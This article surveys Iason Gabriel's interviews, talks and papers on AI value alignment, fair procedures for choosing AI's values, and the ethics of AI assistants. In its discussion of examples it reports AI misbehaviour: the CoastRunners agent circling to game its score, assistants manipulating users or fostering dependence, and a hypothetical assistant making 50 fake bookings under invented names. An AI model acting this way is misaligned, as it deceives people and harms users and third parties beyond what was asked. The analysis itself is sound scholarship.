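# Iason Gabriel's interviews and talks on AI values and AI assistants

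## Who Iason Gabriel is, where he has spoken, and what he means by value alignment

Iason Gabriel is a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. He works on value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Since 2020 he has argued in papers, podcasts and talks that this task is partly political, because engineers can work out how to give a machine values, but someone still has to decide which values and whose values to give it.

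Gabriel took a doctorate in political philosophy at Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to MINT's *Iason Gabriel*, a biography from a research group he is affiliated with. me.sh's *Iason Gabriel* says he joined DeepMind in August 2017 and leads a team called Humanity, Ethics and Alignment, but both claims deserve some caution because the profile was compiled automatically. His title is better sourced, since a podcast listing from November 2025 gives it as Senior Staff Research Scientist. TIME's *Iason Gabriel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, says political theorists are rare at big technology companies.

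### The interviews and talks

His main public appearances on these subjects, in order:

- 3 September 2020: Lucas Perry interviewed him for just under two hours about his first paper on alignment, in the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a full transcript.
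- 23 December 2020: John Danaher, who writes on law and philosophy, covered the same paper in episode *87* of Philosophical Disquisitions (2020). Audio, with show notes.
- 20 March 2024: SRI (2024), the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, hosted a seminar by him on "The ethics of advanced AI assistants".
- 7 July 2024: Justin Hendrix interviewed him together with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, about a long paper on AI assistants to which both had contributed. The recording, Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (2024), runs to nearly 54 minutes, and Hendrix (2024) published a lightly edited transcript under the same title.
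- November 2024: the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him on the same paper for his employer's own podcast, in Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel*. A shortened text followed in March 2025, as Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025).
- 29 January 2025: a lunchtime seminar at Oxford, "A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims", which appears in Oxford Talks' *Dr Iason Gabriel*.
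- 26 November 2025: Daniel Bashir spoke with him for 58 minutes on The Gradient Podcast about value alignment, "technology and worldmaking", and the effects of AI on individuals and society. The episode is Bashir's *Iason Gabriel* (2025).

The Perry and Hendrix transcripts are the best evidence here of what Gabriel thinks, because they give whole answers along with the questions that prompted them. Vallor supplied several of the most vivid examples in the Hendrix conversation, so it matters who is speaking there. The Fry text needs more care because Google made the podcast and cut the conversation "for clarity and length", and the team that sells Google's office software published it under an introduction about new Google products. Hendrix asked whether private companies, or the present form of capitalism, could handle this kind of technology, but nobody presses Gabriel on Google's own incentives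 in the published Fry text. TIME did raise the issue, noting that Google now makes most of its money from advertising, which its founders warned in 1998 would bias search engines against their users.

The Perry interview is the best source for what Gabriel means by value alignment. It is the longest, and he gave it two years before ChatGPT was released, when much of what he said about AI systems was speculation.

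### A technical part and a normative part

Gabriel told Perry that he takes the goal of properly aligning powerful AI with human values from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He splits the problem into a technical part, which is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which is what values, or whose, should be built in.

Gabriel doubts that the technical and philosophical parts of alignment are independent, because the way engineers build a system may already favour some values over others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the paper behind the interview, he calls the opposing view the "simple thesis". On this view, which some researchers have roughly held, engineers can first solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load any values they like afterwards, and the philosophy can wait.

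His example is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, so if the reward measures happiness, the method and the theory nearly coincide. Rights are harder to fit into this method. If a person has a right not to be killed, no amount of benefit to others makes killing them permissible, but a system that trades everything off against everything else has no natural way to represent such a limit. Engineers can try to maximise reward subject to fixed constraints, which Gabriel's paper mentions as perhaps the most promising fix, but someone has to specify the constraints completely in advance, and the trained agent tends to respect them only approximately.

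Virtue ethics is even harder to implement in a machine. It defines the right action by the qualities of character it displays, which depend on the situation and are hard to reduce to a simple formula for a machine to maximise. A Kantian agent would have to examine its own reasons for acting and ask whether everyone could act on them, and in 2020 it was hard to say what that would mean for a machine.

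Perry reasonably objected that the calculations would be impossibly hard for a system trying to maximise happiness, so it might learn to respect rights and practise virtues as the best available means, much as human utilitarians do. Gabriel called this an interesting conjecture but was not persuaded. He thought that things like human dignity and animal welfare are adequately protected only if they matter in themselves. A right justified only by its usefulness for happiness could be overridden if the calculation went against it.

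Gabriel himself called all of this conjecture, since nobody had tried to build a complete utilitarian or Kantian agent. Later practice undercuts perhaps half of it. Developers now train language models partly on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to rules in plain English, and a model's judgement of which answers fit the rules better then supplies the reward. These rules can refer to rights or virtues as easily as to amounts of happiness, and they can include reasons. So reward-maximising training does not tie a system to utilitarian content. The worry about guarantees remains, because the model still learns the rules through a score, and training on a score produces a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, whereas a believer in rights wants a fixed limit.

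The two parts also connect in the other direction. Gabriel argues that engineers can't avoid choosing values by having the system learn them from examples of good conduct, using methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers a goal from observed behaviour. Somebody still has to choose the examples, which means deciding who counts as a moral expert and whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths and fanatics.

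This rests on the distinction, usually credited to David Hume, between what is and what ought to be. Even a perfect survey of human moral beliefs would not show whether those beliefs were right, and Gabriel thinks past societies may have agreed widely on values that turned out to be mistaken. He cited the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which, as he recalled, several million people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Nearly everyone preferred that the car kill fewer people. He believed that respondents in many parts of the world also rated the lives of the rich above those of the poor, and a system trained on the raw answers would learn that preference too.

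### Six targets

Researchers use "values" to mean quite different things, which Gabriel sorts into six possible targets for alignment. He orders them so that the fault in each one is the reason for trying the next.

The simplest target is instructions, where the agent does what its user tells it to do. The problem is that the agent takes the instructions literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. The paper's modern counterpart is CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it drove in circles indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race.

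So perhaps the agent should follow the intention behind the words, which requires a good understanding of language and custom. Gabriel told Perry that it was right to spend a lot of technical effort on closing the gap between what people say and what they mean. In 2024 he told Hendrix that getting systems to follow human instructions was "something that we're now able to do". But he does not think following intentions is enough, for two reasons he gave in 2020. First, intentions are incomplete plans, so a powerful system will face choices its user never thought about and will have to settle them by default. Second, people sometimes intend things that are foolish, self-destructive or malicious, and understanding those intentions better does not help and may make things worse.

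Behaviour might fill in the blanks. Under the third target, revealed preferences, the system watches what people choose and infers what they want. The data are plentiful and economists have studied the method closely. But any stretch of behaviour is consistent with a large set of different goals, and people's everyday choices are a poor guide to what they would want in an emergency. Gabriel's moral objections go deeper:

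- People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction.
- They have preferences about how other people should live, including about other people's sexuality, and sometimes they simply want others to fail.
- They adapt. Someone who has had few opportunities may want little because they have learned to expect little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

An AI that served adapted preferences faithfully would help to keep people where they are.

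The obvious correction is to ask what people would want if they were informed and rational. Gabriel calls these ideal preferences in the interview and informed preferences in the paper. This correction removes preferences based on plain mistakes, but whether it also removes malicious ones depends on what "rational" means, and philosophers disagree about that. Hume thought that a fully informed and rational person could still want almost anything, including the ruin of others, so on his view the correction lets malice through. Kant and his successors hold that goals can be irrational as well as means, so that someone who gives up health and friendship to count blades of grass is irrational however well informed they are. On their view, someone must first establish which goals are rational, and even philosophers who accept the principle disagree about which goals qualify. Gabriel advised against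 waiting for philosophers to settle the dispute.

He therefore turns to interests, meaning what is objectively good for a person. Most people, he says, accept that health, security, shelter, education and relationships belong to a good life. He says the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which measures welfare by what people are able to do, has some support across cultures. He told Perry that interests make "a good proximate goal". He seems right that people broadly agree on the list, but that agreement is less convincing as guidance for a machine, because the hard cases are those where two items conflict, such as a person's health and their freedom to neglect it.

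Gabriel's own objection is that an act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Theft can be in the thief's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat can be in a whole society's interest if it prevents violence. Appealing to interests also doesn't settle how to share benefits between people, whether animals and future generations count, or whether the natural world has worth of its own. He remarked that without answers to those questions, aligning AI with interests indirectly leads to something close to a utilitarian AI.

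The sixth target is values, meaning that the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel's account does not require values to be objective facts. He points out that, in practice, developers can only align a system with beliefs about value, and that such beliefs are worth following in part because they help communities to cooperate. The main advantage of this target is that moral principles can rank the other five. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they like unless they would harm someone else, and an AI built on it would follow its user's intentions up to that limit. But Gabriel admits that this definition still faces both of the original difficulties, which values to use and who picks them.

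His list also shows another drawback, though he does not dwell on it. From the third target onwards, each target relies less on what the user has said or done and more on someone else's judgement of what the user should have.

### The film recommender, and how much to aim for

Gabriel illustrated this to Perry with a system that recommends films. His example started with preferences, but it easily extends to the first two targets, instructions and intentions. If a parent asks for something with sharks, a system that follows instructions offers documentaries, cartoons and horror films. One that follows intentions works out that the film is for a six-year-old and leaves out the horror.

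The rest of the example is Gabriel's. If the recommender is built around what the viewer wants at this moment, it serves a stream of stimulating, low-quality films that keep the viewer hooked and quite happy. If it serves second-order desires, which are desires about what sort of person to be, a viewer who would like to be more highbrow starts to see art-house films. These desires are close to the ideal preferences on his list, although he defines those preferences by what people endorse on reflection. A recommender aimed at the viewer's interests would offer knowledge and useful skills, perhaps through a cooking programme. One that aimed to improve the viewer's moral judgement might bring up factory farming or climate change. Gabriel separately asks whether the system is promoting the viewer's goals at all or somebody else's.

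This example doesn't require advanced AI. The catalogue could be the same in every case, and only the definition of success would change. The later targets are not clearly better than the earlier ones, because someone who sat down to watch a comedy and got a film about slaughterhouses could reasonably ask who had the authority to make that choice for them.

Perry was enthusiastic about systems that improve their users, and imagined a YouTube that would turn people into who they had always wished to be. Gabriel responded by distinguishing two levels of ambition. Minimalist alignment means avoiding very bad outcomes by building safe systems and keeping them within some range of values that is not terrible. Maximalist alignment means trying for the best version of the technology, morally and humanly. The recommender that keeps its viewers hooked might well meet the minimalist standard, but it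 would be a poor result by the maximalist one.

Gabriel leans towards the maximalists. He said that a technology can be safe and still not be that good for you or for the world. When Perry suggested that competition between companies and countries would defeat such hopes, Gabriel answered that designers who lower their ideals in advance will probably build worse systems than they could have. That is a fair reason to keep a high ideal in view but a weaker reason to act on one, because people agree much more readily about what would be a disaster than about what would be best. The difficulty is greater in the paper, where he defines the maximalist aim as alignment with "the correct or best scheme of human values" for a society or the whole world, but rejects the search for a single true morality as the way to get there. In the interview, he said that the richer the vision of human flourishing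 designers want to realise, the more it has to be one that people have reflected on and endorsed together, from a variety of points of view.

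## Who may decide which values AI follows

Gabriel thinks that being right about values doesn't give anyone the authority to build them into a technology that reshapes other people's lives, so he wants people to endorse AI's values together. In the 2020 paper, he therefore said theorists should look for fair principles for AI rather than true ones. He defended that choice at length in the Future of Life Institute interview.

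### The case against a true moral theory

The argument starts from Hume's gap between is and ought. Perry suggested bridging it with one minimal axiom, such as the writer Sam Harris's principle that we should avoid the worst possible misery for everyone. Gabriel replied that "pain is bad" is a strong answer to someone who thinks nothing matters, but it is already a claim about value, so it does not derive values from facts. He also saw no reason to start from such a minimal axiom, because richer ideas, such as the value of sentient life and fair treatment for people of equal standing, already have wide support and can be argued for and against.

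John Rawls, the American political philosopher who influenced much of Gabriel's thinking, held that people who can think freely and without coercion reach different conclusions about what is good. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. On this view, people can disagree even when they have all thought hard about a question, and further debate won't necessarily bring them to agree.

Gabriel objects to what he calls the true moral theory approach, in which philosophers reflect until they find the correct morality and engineers then align AI with it. He doubts that anyone could know they had found it. Many people in history thought they had, and often went on to do terrible things to others. Even if someone had the true theory and good grounds for believing it, Gabriel thinks they would have no right to impose it on people who reject it, particularly through a technology with "world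 shaping properties".

Gabriel asked Perry how someone who already had the true moral theory should treat the rest of us if we refused to accept it. Political philosophers often read Jean-Jacques Rousseau as saying that such a person could force us to be free. Gabriel calls this domination and says any scheme for aligning AI with many people must avoid it. Under this requirement, no power may impose values on people who have not accepted that power. This second objection matters more than the first because it would still hold if moral knowledge improved a great deal.

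Gabriel acknowledged that this also leaves him in an awkward position. He considers the morality most people hold deeply flawed, for instance on global poverty, so he doesn't want AI simply to adopt it. But he can't force people to live by more enlightened beliefs they don't share. He is looking for a process that leads people to better principles with their agreement. Such a process would give AI legitimacy. To judge legitimacy, Gabriel asks both whether people would consent to what a system does and whether they actually have.

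Gabriel tried to make this case without deciding whether moral truths exist. The psychologist Joshua Greene has observed that groups with fairly decent but different moralities still end up fighting, so it is prudent to agree on shared terms. Gabriel thought even a sceptic could want a world with human rights and recommend it by telling good stories about it. His example of such a sceptic appears in the transcript as "Richard Routley", but the description fits the philosopher Richard Rorty.

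### Three procedures

Perry listed non-domination as a way to choose principles. Gabriel corrected him, saying that non-domination is the condition a procedure must meet and that political theory offers three procedures that might meet it.

An overlapping consensus is the set of moral principles that people around the world already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Gabriel's candidate is human rights. In his summary of the paper for DeepMind, he says that human rights have significant international support in practice and that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. He explained to Perry that people everywhere are fragile and need protection from their environment and from violence, especially by states. In his argument, this fact combined with a value, the moral standing of each person, gives people a right that is part of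 what the philosopher Henry Shue calls a moral minimum. Engineers can't apply this directly, because human rights are traditionally guarantees that states owe their citizens, and Gabriel admitted that it isn't clear what a human rights-based technology would be.

Gabriel looks for shared beliefs that also have "moral robustness", because a whole society can agree on a mistake. But then somebody has to judge which beliefs are robust, and the procedure was meant to avoid leaving that judgment to any one person or group.

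In democratic deliberation, people debate and vote on principles, perhaps in national parliaments or global assemblies, and those they agree to become a sort of constitution for AI. The DeepMind summary places this approach within social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision. Some social choice theorists would merge individual preferences mathematically into a single ranking, but Gabriel finds voting and broad debate more promising. He thought democratic approval was probably necessary for powerful AI, but worried that ordinary politics would make parliaments and international bodies aim too low.

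The veil of ignorance is a way to keep self-interest out of the choice of principles. People who didn't know whether they were rich or poor, or Christian, utilitarian or Kantian, would choose principles that favour nobody in particular. Gabriel guessed that they would choose safe AI under human control and, for some systems, a fair distribution of the benefits across the world. If they followed Rawls's principles, they would want the technology to benefit the worst-off.

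The veil of ignorance can only show what people would consent to, so legitimacy seems to need deliberation as well, which can show what they have consented to. Gabriel hoped the procedures would support one another. Human rights could be the starting point for a global conversation, and impartial reasoning might expose hidden biases in what affluent countries propose. Once a fair process has produced agreement, engineers have the authority to build the results into machines.

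In 2020 Gabriel called any claim of meaningful global consensus on AI values premature. Published principles for AI seemed to be converging on values such as fairness and explainability, but he warned that they might just repeat a "very heavily Western centric, affluent view of ethics". Including more people would probably improve the principles, since, as John Stuart Mill argued, different people see different parts of the truth. But Gabriel put more weight on people's right to a say over technologies that will affect them, which they have even if including them doesn't improve the principles.

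### Testing the veil on real people

Gabriel later helped test the veil experimentally. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for the five online studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* and analysed data from the 2,101 who remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a computer game in a group with three other players. These players were bots, which the researchers disclosed only in the fourth study. Some positions in the group allowed much bigger harvests than others.

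Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping their group. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players who were already doing best. One set of participants chose behind the veil of ignorance, before learning their own position, while a control group chose knowing theirs. After the game, the researchers gave everyone a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their principle and would now lose out under it.

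| Study | Recruited | Set-up | Chose to help the worst-off | Kept a choice that now cost them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger, preregistered | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game, preregistered | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
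| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The figures are odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals, so 2.6 means the odds of the choice were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. The two large studies give the better estimate of the effect, an odds ratio of a little over two.

In study 2, participants behind the veil were more likely than the control group to stick with their principle only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. Among people who had made that choice, 66% behind the veil and 30% in the control group stuck with it when it no longer suited them. Among those who had chosen the biggest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%.

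Rawls predicted that people behind a veil would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the total. The studies support Rawls's prediction, although participants might have chosen cautiously in case they drew a bad position. When Weidinger and colleagues checked for this in study 1, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political orientation at most 2.5%, and unprompted mentions of fairness 51.2%. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some of the talk of fairness may be rationalisation.

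In study 5, the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the phrase about helping the "most disadvantaged" players, which suggests that wording matters. A more serious limit for Gabriel's purposes is that the game hid only people's positions. In his 2020 account, the veil also hides their moral beliefs, because moral disagreement is the problem he wants to solve. The experiments are decent evidence that ignorance makes people less selfish, but unselfish utilitarians and Kantians would still disagree.

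### Three challenges from Perry

Perry asked about religious fundamentalists who might reject building advanced AI as playing God. Gabriel conceded that some people will not compromise, so even a pluralist scheme may have to impose values on them and, in a sense, dominate them. He accepted that this suggests pluralism rests on a moral claim that people are entitled to non-domination as long as they are prepared not to dominate others and accept that everyone is morally equal. He wasn't entirely sure about this and left it for further investigation.

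Gabriel partly defended his position by saying that the limits on acceptable disagreement are quite minimal, and that people who reject human rights reject something that many people endorse on reflection. This shows that few people would be overruled, but it does not give those few a reason to accept being overruled. I would take his concession at face value and read his position as a moral view about equality, which he thinks many other moral views can share but which is not neutral between all of them.

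Perry then imagined a vastly wiser being that tells humanity how to live, as a parent does with a child. He suspected that non-domination matters only because humans are bad at knowing what is good for one another. Gabriel replied that someone who accepts the being's advice, with enough information and without coercion, is very probably not dominated. The hard case is someone who refuses the advice and is told it's for their own good. Gabriel thought that non-domination also protects autonomy, which has value because people can think and decide for themselves, and that even an "amazing, amazing paternalist" would need political legitimacy. Someone who cares only about welfare can reject the premise about autonomy, which Gabriel didn't try to prove.

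The last challenge was the long reflection, an idea Perry associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to nearly zero, then spend a very long time thinking about ethics before deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. Gabriel worried that this would mean neglecting poverty and disease. Perry explained that relieving them wouldn't have to wait. Gabriel accepted this but still doubted that anyone could pause technological development during the reflection.

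His main objection was that if the reflection is a thousand-year philosophy conference, it will end with the philosophers meeting reasonable people who disagree with them. The philosophers will be more confident than before, but that won't give them any more right to impose their conclusions. If the reflection is instead a worldwide conversation about where humanity should go, it would be just as valuable now.

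Perry hoped that good enough arguments could persuade any mind. Gabriel thought this unlikely, since moral progress has usually taken much more than giving reasons. But if such an argument exists, he said, its supporters can put it through the political process and win everyone over. This is a good reply, because believers in moral truth lose nothing if they are right about persuasion. If they are wrong about persuasion but right about morality, they could lose a lot, and Gabriel accepted that some options might then remain unavailable.

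### Who runs the procedures

Perry also asked how to choose between procedures, given that a privileged few in the West were making that choice. Gabriel agreed that the question was fundamental and proposed including more people in the conversation. That helps, but somebody still has to decide whom to invite and what counts as a result.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had written a 2023 paper on language models with Gabriel, made this problem more precise in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024). She said that developers who want to reflect many people's values have to decide what counts as a value, which population to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts. These decisions rest on assumptions about what makes a choice legitimate, which developers usually leave unstated. She warned of "pluralistic washings", in which projects add a few perspectives without engaging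 with theories of democracy or pluralism. She was criticising the field in general, and part of her criticism doesn't apply to Gabriel because he states his theory of legitimacy. But his three procedures leave most of these practical decisions open, and deciding them differently could produce quite different principles.

Current training methods also seem to fall well short of his standard. In a 2025 article, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human ratings of a model's answers, and constitutional AI. According to MINT Research's summary, they concluded that none of these methods gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree.

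Bashir goes further in *some notes on value alignment*. He admires Gabriel's work but thinks it "largely brackets who controls the procedures" and would succeed if relatively benign people were in charge. Vallor's later demand for shared decision-making power is a similar criticism. Bashir also doubts that procedures can settle conflicts between fundamental commitments. For example, a libertarian and a socialist may disagree about property itself, and therefore about whether workers displaced by AI deserve a share of the gains. Because there is no neutral ground between them, whoever controls the procedure has even more power.

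Bashir also questions the liberal starting point, drawing on the philosopher Yuk Hui's argument that there is no single universal technology. Hui describes many "cosmotechnics", ways of making things that each depend on a culture's picture of the universe and its moral order. Under the Chinese idea of *tianxia*, government drew its legitimacy from harmony with the heavens rather than from fair procedure. Bashir suggests that people in such a society might never ask whose values a machine should have, because their understanding of technology would already include moral order.

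This limits Gabriel's claim to start from common ground. Confucian thinkers may find reasons to support human rights without accepting that a rule's legitimacy comes from a fair procedure. But Bashir also says that *tianxia* is not possible for people who no longer believe in Heaven as a moral authority, so it is not much of an alternative for AI developers today. His question about control is harder to dismiss, and it also applies within liberal societies.

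### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel's later work gives fair procedures an even bigger role. In a 2022 essay on justice, Gabriel argued that some AI systems fall under egalitarian norms because of where people use them. Those norms require the systems to meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

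In his Oxford talk *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) turned this into an account of alignment itself. He criticised two popular goals for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He argued that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. He also argued that both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify what a system does to the people it affects. For example, if an AI agent negotiates rent for a landlord, the landlord's intentions don't justify the agent's actions to the tenant.

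Gabriel argues instead that the right target for alignment is whatever principles come out of fair processes. He made the same case in *A Matter of Principle?*, a paper from the same year with his Google colleague Geoff Keeling. In 2020 he had treated fair procedures as a way to choose values when people disagree, but in the later work they help define what alignment is. It seems to follow that a company could write excellent rules on its own, train a model to follow them perfectly, and still fail to align it. This fits Gabriel's view of legitimacy but gives developers little guidance on what to do before a fair process exists.

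The two versions differ on how much the principles would settle. The Oxford abstract offers "a fuller set of principles", whereas the abstract of the paper with Keeling offers a complete one. The more modest claim is easier to believe. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites findings that in a substantial share of preference training data, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) raises a similar problem about the teams that answered OpenAI's call for public input on AI's rules. Most tried to produce general principles, but it is often unclear when a system is upholding a principle or what it should do when two conflict. So even if the principles are chosen fairly, someone or something still has to interpret them.

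The AI itself might do part of that work. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, the idea that an AI should approximate the agreement people would reach while limiting the effort it puts into working it out. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could both identify principles and guide a machine's moral reasoning. A machine that reasons this way could at most estimate what people would accept, so it would still be unclear whether they have accepted it.

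Gabriel returned to pluralism in a November 2025 episode of *The Gradient* with Bashir. The episode's outline begins its discussion of language models with civility and agonism, the view that open conflict is part of healthy politics. Agonism challenges any search for agreed principles, because an agreement can hide who lost the argument and make it harder for them to reopen it. Gabriel had left some room for this view in 2020, when he told Perry that humanity should proceed by small steps, "possibly in perpetuity", and keep each one open to negotiation and democratic control.

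The conversation then moved to overlapping consensus and two problems in Rawls's theory, justification and stability. Justification concerns whether people have good reason to accept a set of principles, and stability concerns whether they will keep supporting those principles once they live under them. The experiments with Weidinger offer a little evidence on stability, since people behind the veil were more willing to keep a principle that had started to disadvantage them, though they had lived with it for only one round of a tree-harvesting game.

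## How an assistant should weigh its user against everyone else

Even with fairly chosen principles, an AI that works for one person will repeatedly face conflicts between that person and everyone else. Gabriel took up this problem in his work on AI assistants. He told Hendrix in 2024 that an assistant is an agent that helps its user with many tasks in different areas of life, and can take a long series of actions without the user stepping in. In the text of the Fry interview that Google Workspace published, he said an assistant has a special relationship with its user and does what the user says "within reason". Much of his work on assistants is about what should count as reasonable.

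*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. Gabriel and his colleagues deliberately left moral standards out of the definition, so an agent that runs a scam exactly as its user expects is still an assistant. The limits on what an assistant may do therefore have to come from outside the definition.

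Gabriel told Fry that the paper took almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models. He and his co-leads, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, came to expect that developers would build agents on top of these models, and wondered what a society with "a million or a billion agents" would be like. They asked economists, sociologists, computer scientists and other specialists to apply their fields to that world. Privacy researchers, for example, considered what privacy would mean once agents dealt with one another on people's behalf. The paper came out in April 2024 with 57 authors and, by TIME's count, 274 pages.

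Gabriel and colleagues call their method speculative because much of the technology didn't exist yet. They thought that by the time firm evidence arrived, it would be too late to change much. They also expected blind spots, because experts had done most of the writing and hadn't used participatory methods to include others whom assistants would affect. Of the 57 authors, 52 listed a Google affiliation.

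### Four parties

An agent that acts in the world can carry out its instructions perfectly and still wrong somebody. Gabriel told Hendrix that an agent's actions often affect someone else, who may have rights or needs that the user never considered. In 2020 he was mainly concerned about flaws in users' intentions, but his 2024 argument applies even if the user means well and the AI understands them completely. He concluded that alignment is "a multi-party question".

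Gabriel and colleagues count four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who don't use assistants at all. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and they list six ways this can happen:

- **The AI over the user.** A system that is supposed to meet its user's goals manipulates the user into having goals that are easier to meet.
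- **The AI over society.** The system manipulates its user in a way that also spreads misinformation to other people.
- **The user over society.** Someone uses software to buy up large numbers of tickets and resell them at a profit, which pushes up the price for everybody else.
- **The developer over the user.** A company designs its assistant to keep people dependent on it, or to draw out personal information that the company can use elsewhere.
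- **The developer over society.** A company makes money from an assistant and leaves others to bear the environmental costs.
- **Society over the user.** A government restricts people's use of their assistants too tightly for the sake of national security.

They add two cases in which nobody gains. An assistant may harm its user by breaking down, or by weakening the user's skills over many years. It may also harm society, for instance by treating people unfairly, without benefiting its user or developer.

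The list leaves out assistants that favour the user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections might do this by denying a company data it wants, but Gabriel and colleagues see that as a possible commercial problem, not necessarily a moral one. They also see nothing wrong with a user frustrating the AI's own goals, because they assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing. So although they write of the "competing claims and needs of users, developers and society", only users and society can be wronged in their scheme, which is a fairly demanding standard for a company's own researchers to propose.

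The difficult word in their account is "disproportionately", because people expect an assistant to take their side to some extent, so it can't be strictly impartial. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition can settle many cases, and they leave the rest to principles that a society chooses through fair deliberation. Their scheme is therefore more useful for identifying who loses out when someone else benefits than for deciding how much loss is acceptable.

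Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that society set broad limits and let users choose freely within them, much like Mill's harm principle. This approach is less simple than it looks, because helping one person often leaves another worse off. An assistant that answers its user honestly, for example, may reveal a third person's secrets. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that an assistant should always weigh the user's benefit against the other person's loss, because privacy is partly a matter of rights, and rights are not simply interests to be traded off. Rights also help to distinguish wrongdoing from ordinary competition, as when someone books the last table in a restaurant and disappoints the next caller without violating their rights.

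### Fifty fake bookings

Vallor gave Hendrix an example of an assistant that does go too far. A user asks it to book an anniversary dinner somewhere quiet and uncrowded. The assistant reserves a table at a restaurant the user likes, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the other tables will be empty. The user gets a quiet evening, but the restaurant loses its customers and other people lose a fair chance of a table.

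The request was harmless, and Vallor's point is that the user might never have predicted how the machine would fulfil it. But the example is weaker as an argument against following intentions. Most people who want a quiet dinner don't want to defraud a restaurant, so an assistant that understood them well would have found another way. This assistant made the same kind of mistake as the CoastRunners agent. Intentions fail as a standard only if the user would be delighted to hear about the fake bookings, in which case the assistant would need some rule that protects other people.

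A milder version is harder to judge. Suppose the assistant makes three reservations at different restaurants in the user's real name, then cancels two an hour before dinner. Some people already do this, and restaurants can cope with it now and then. If every assistant in a city did it, restaurants would struggle to plan an evening. Each user would have done very little harm, so checking assistants one at a time isn't enough.

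### Many assistants at once

Hendrix asked whether the restaurant might have its own bot that pushed back, with a lot of conflict between assistants happening out of sight. Gabriel thought a "disorganized deployment" could lead to this, and that it would matter more if the assistants were competing for hospital appointments. He wanted interaction protocols (shared rules for how agents deal with one another) to keep the competition beneficial. In other areas, he wanted assistants to cooperate on fair terms, perhaps by taking turns.

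Gabriel, Edward Hughes, Keeling and Allan Dafoe examine this problem in a chapter of the 2024 paper. In their example, Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Suppose the town has one restaurant of each kind, and Rita and Robert each value dinner together at their own favourite at 2, dinner together at the other's favourite at 1, and dinner alone at 0. If both assistants insist, Rita and Robert each get 0. If only one gives way, they get 3 between them. Taking turns doesn't raise that total, but it gives each of them an average of 1.5 over time, whereas if the same assistant always gave way, one person would always get 2 and the other 1.

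An assistant that serves only its user's interests has a reason to avoid taking turns. If Rita's assistant books the sushi restaurant a split second earlier and refuses to change the booking, Robert does best by going along with it. The assistants that commit fastest and hardest will get the most for their users, which could start an arms race between developers. Gabriel and his co-authors warn that Robert may also come to trust Rita less, without either realising that her assistant is the cause. That may not matter much for a dinner, but they would have serious misgivings if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care.

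Fry made a similar point about buyers, saying that people will want the assistant that gives them an advantage, just as they will want the driverless car that saves their own life. Gabriel agreed, but replied that assistants don't have to meet in "a chaotic market system". They could coordinate as they sought their users' advantage, and he thought this might work much better. He had told Hendrix that city traffic might work like this, since drivers who coordinated could all get where they were going more effectively and pollute less.

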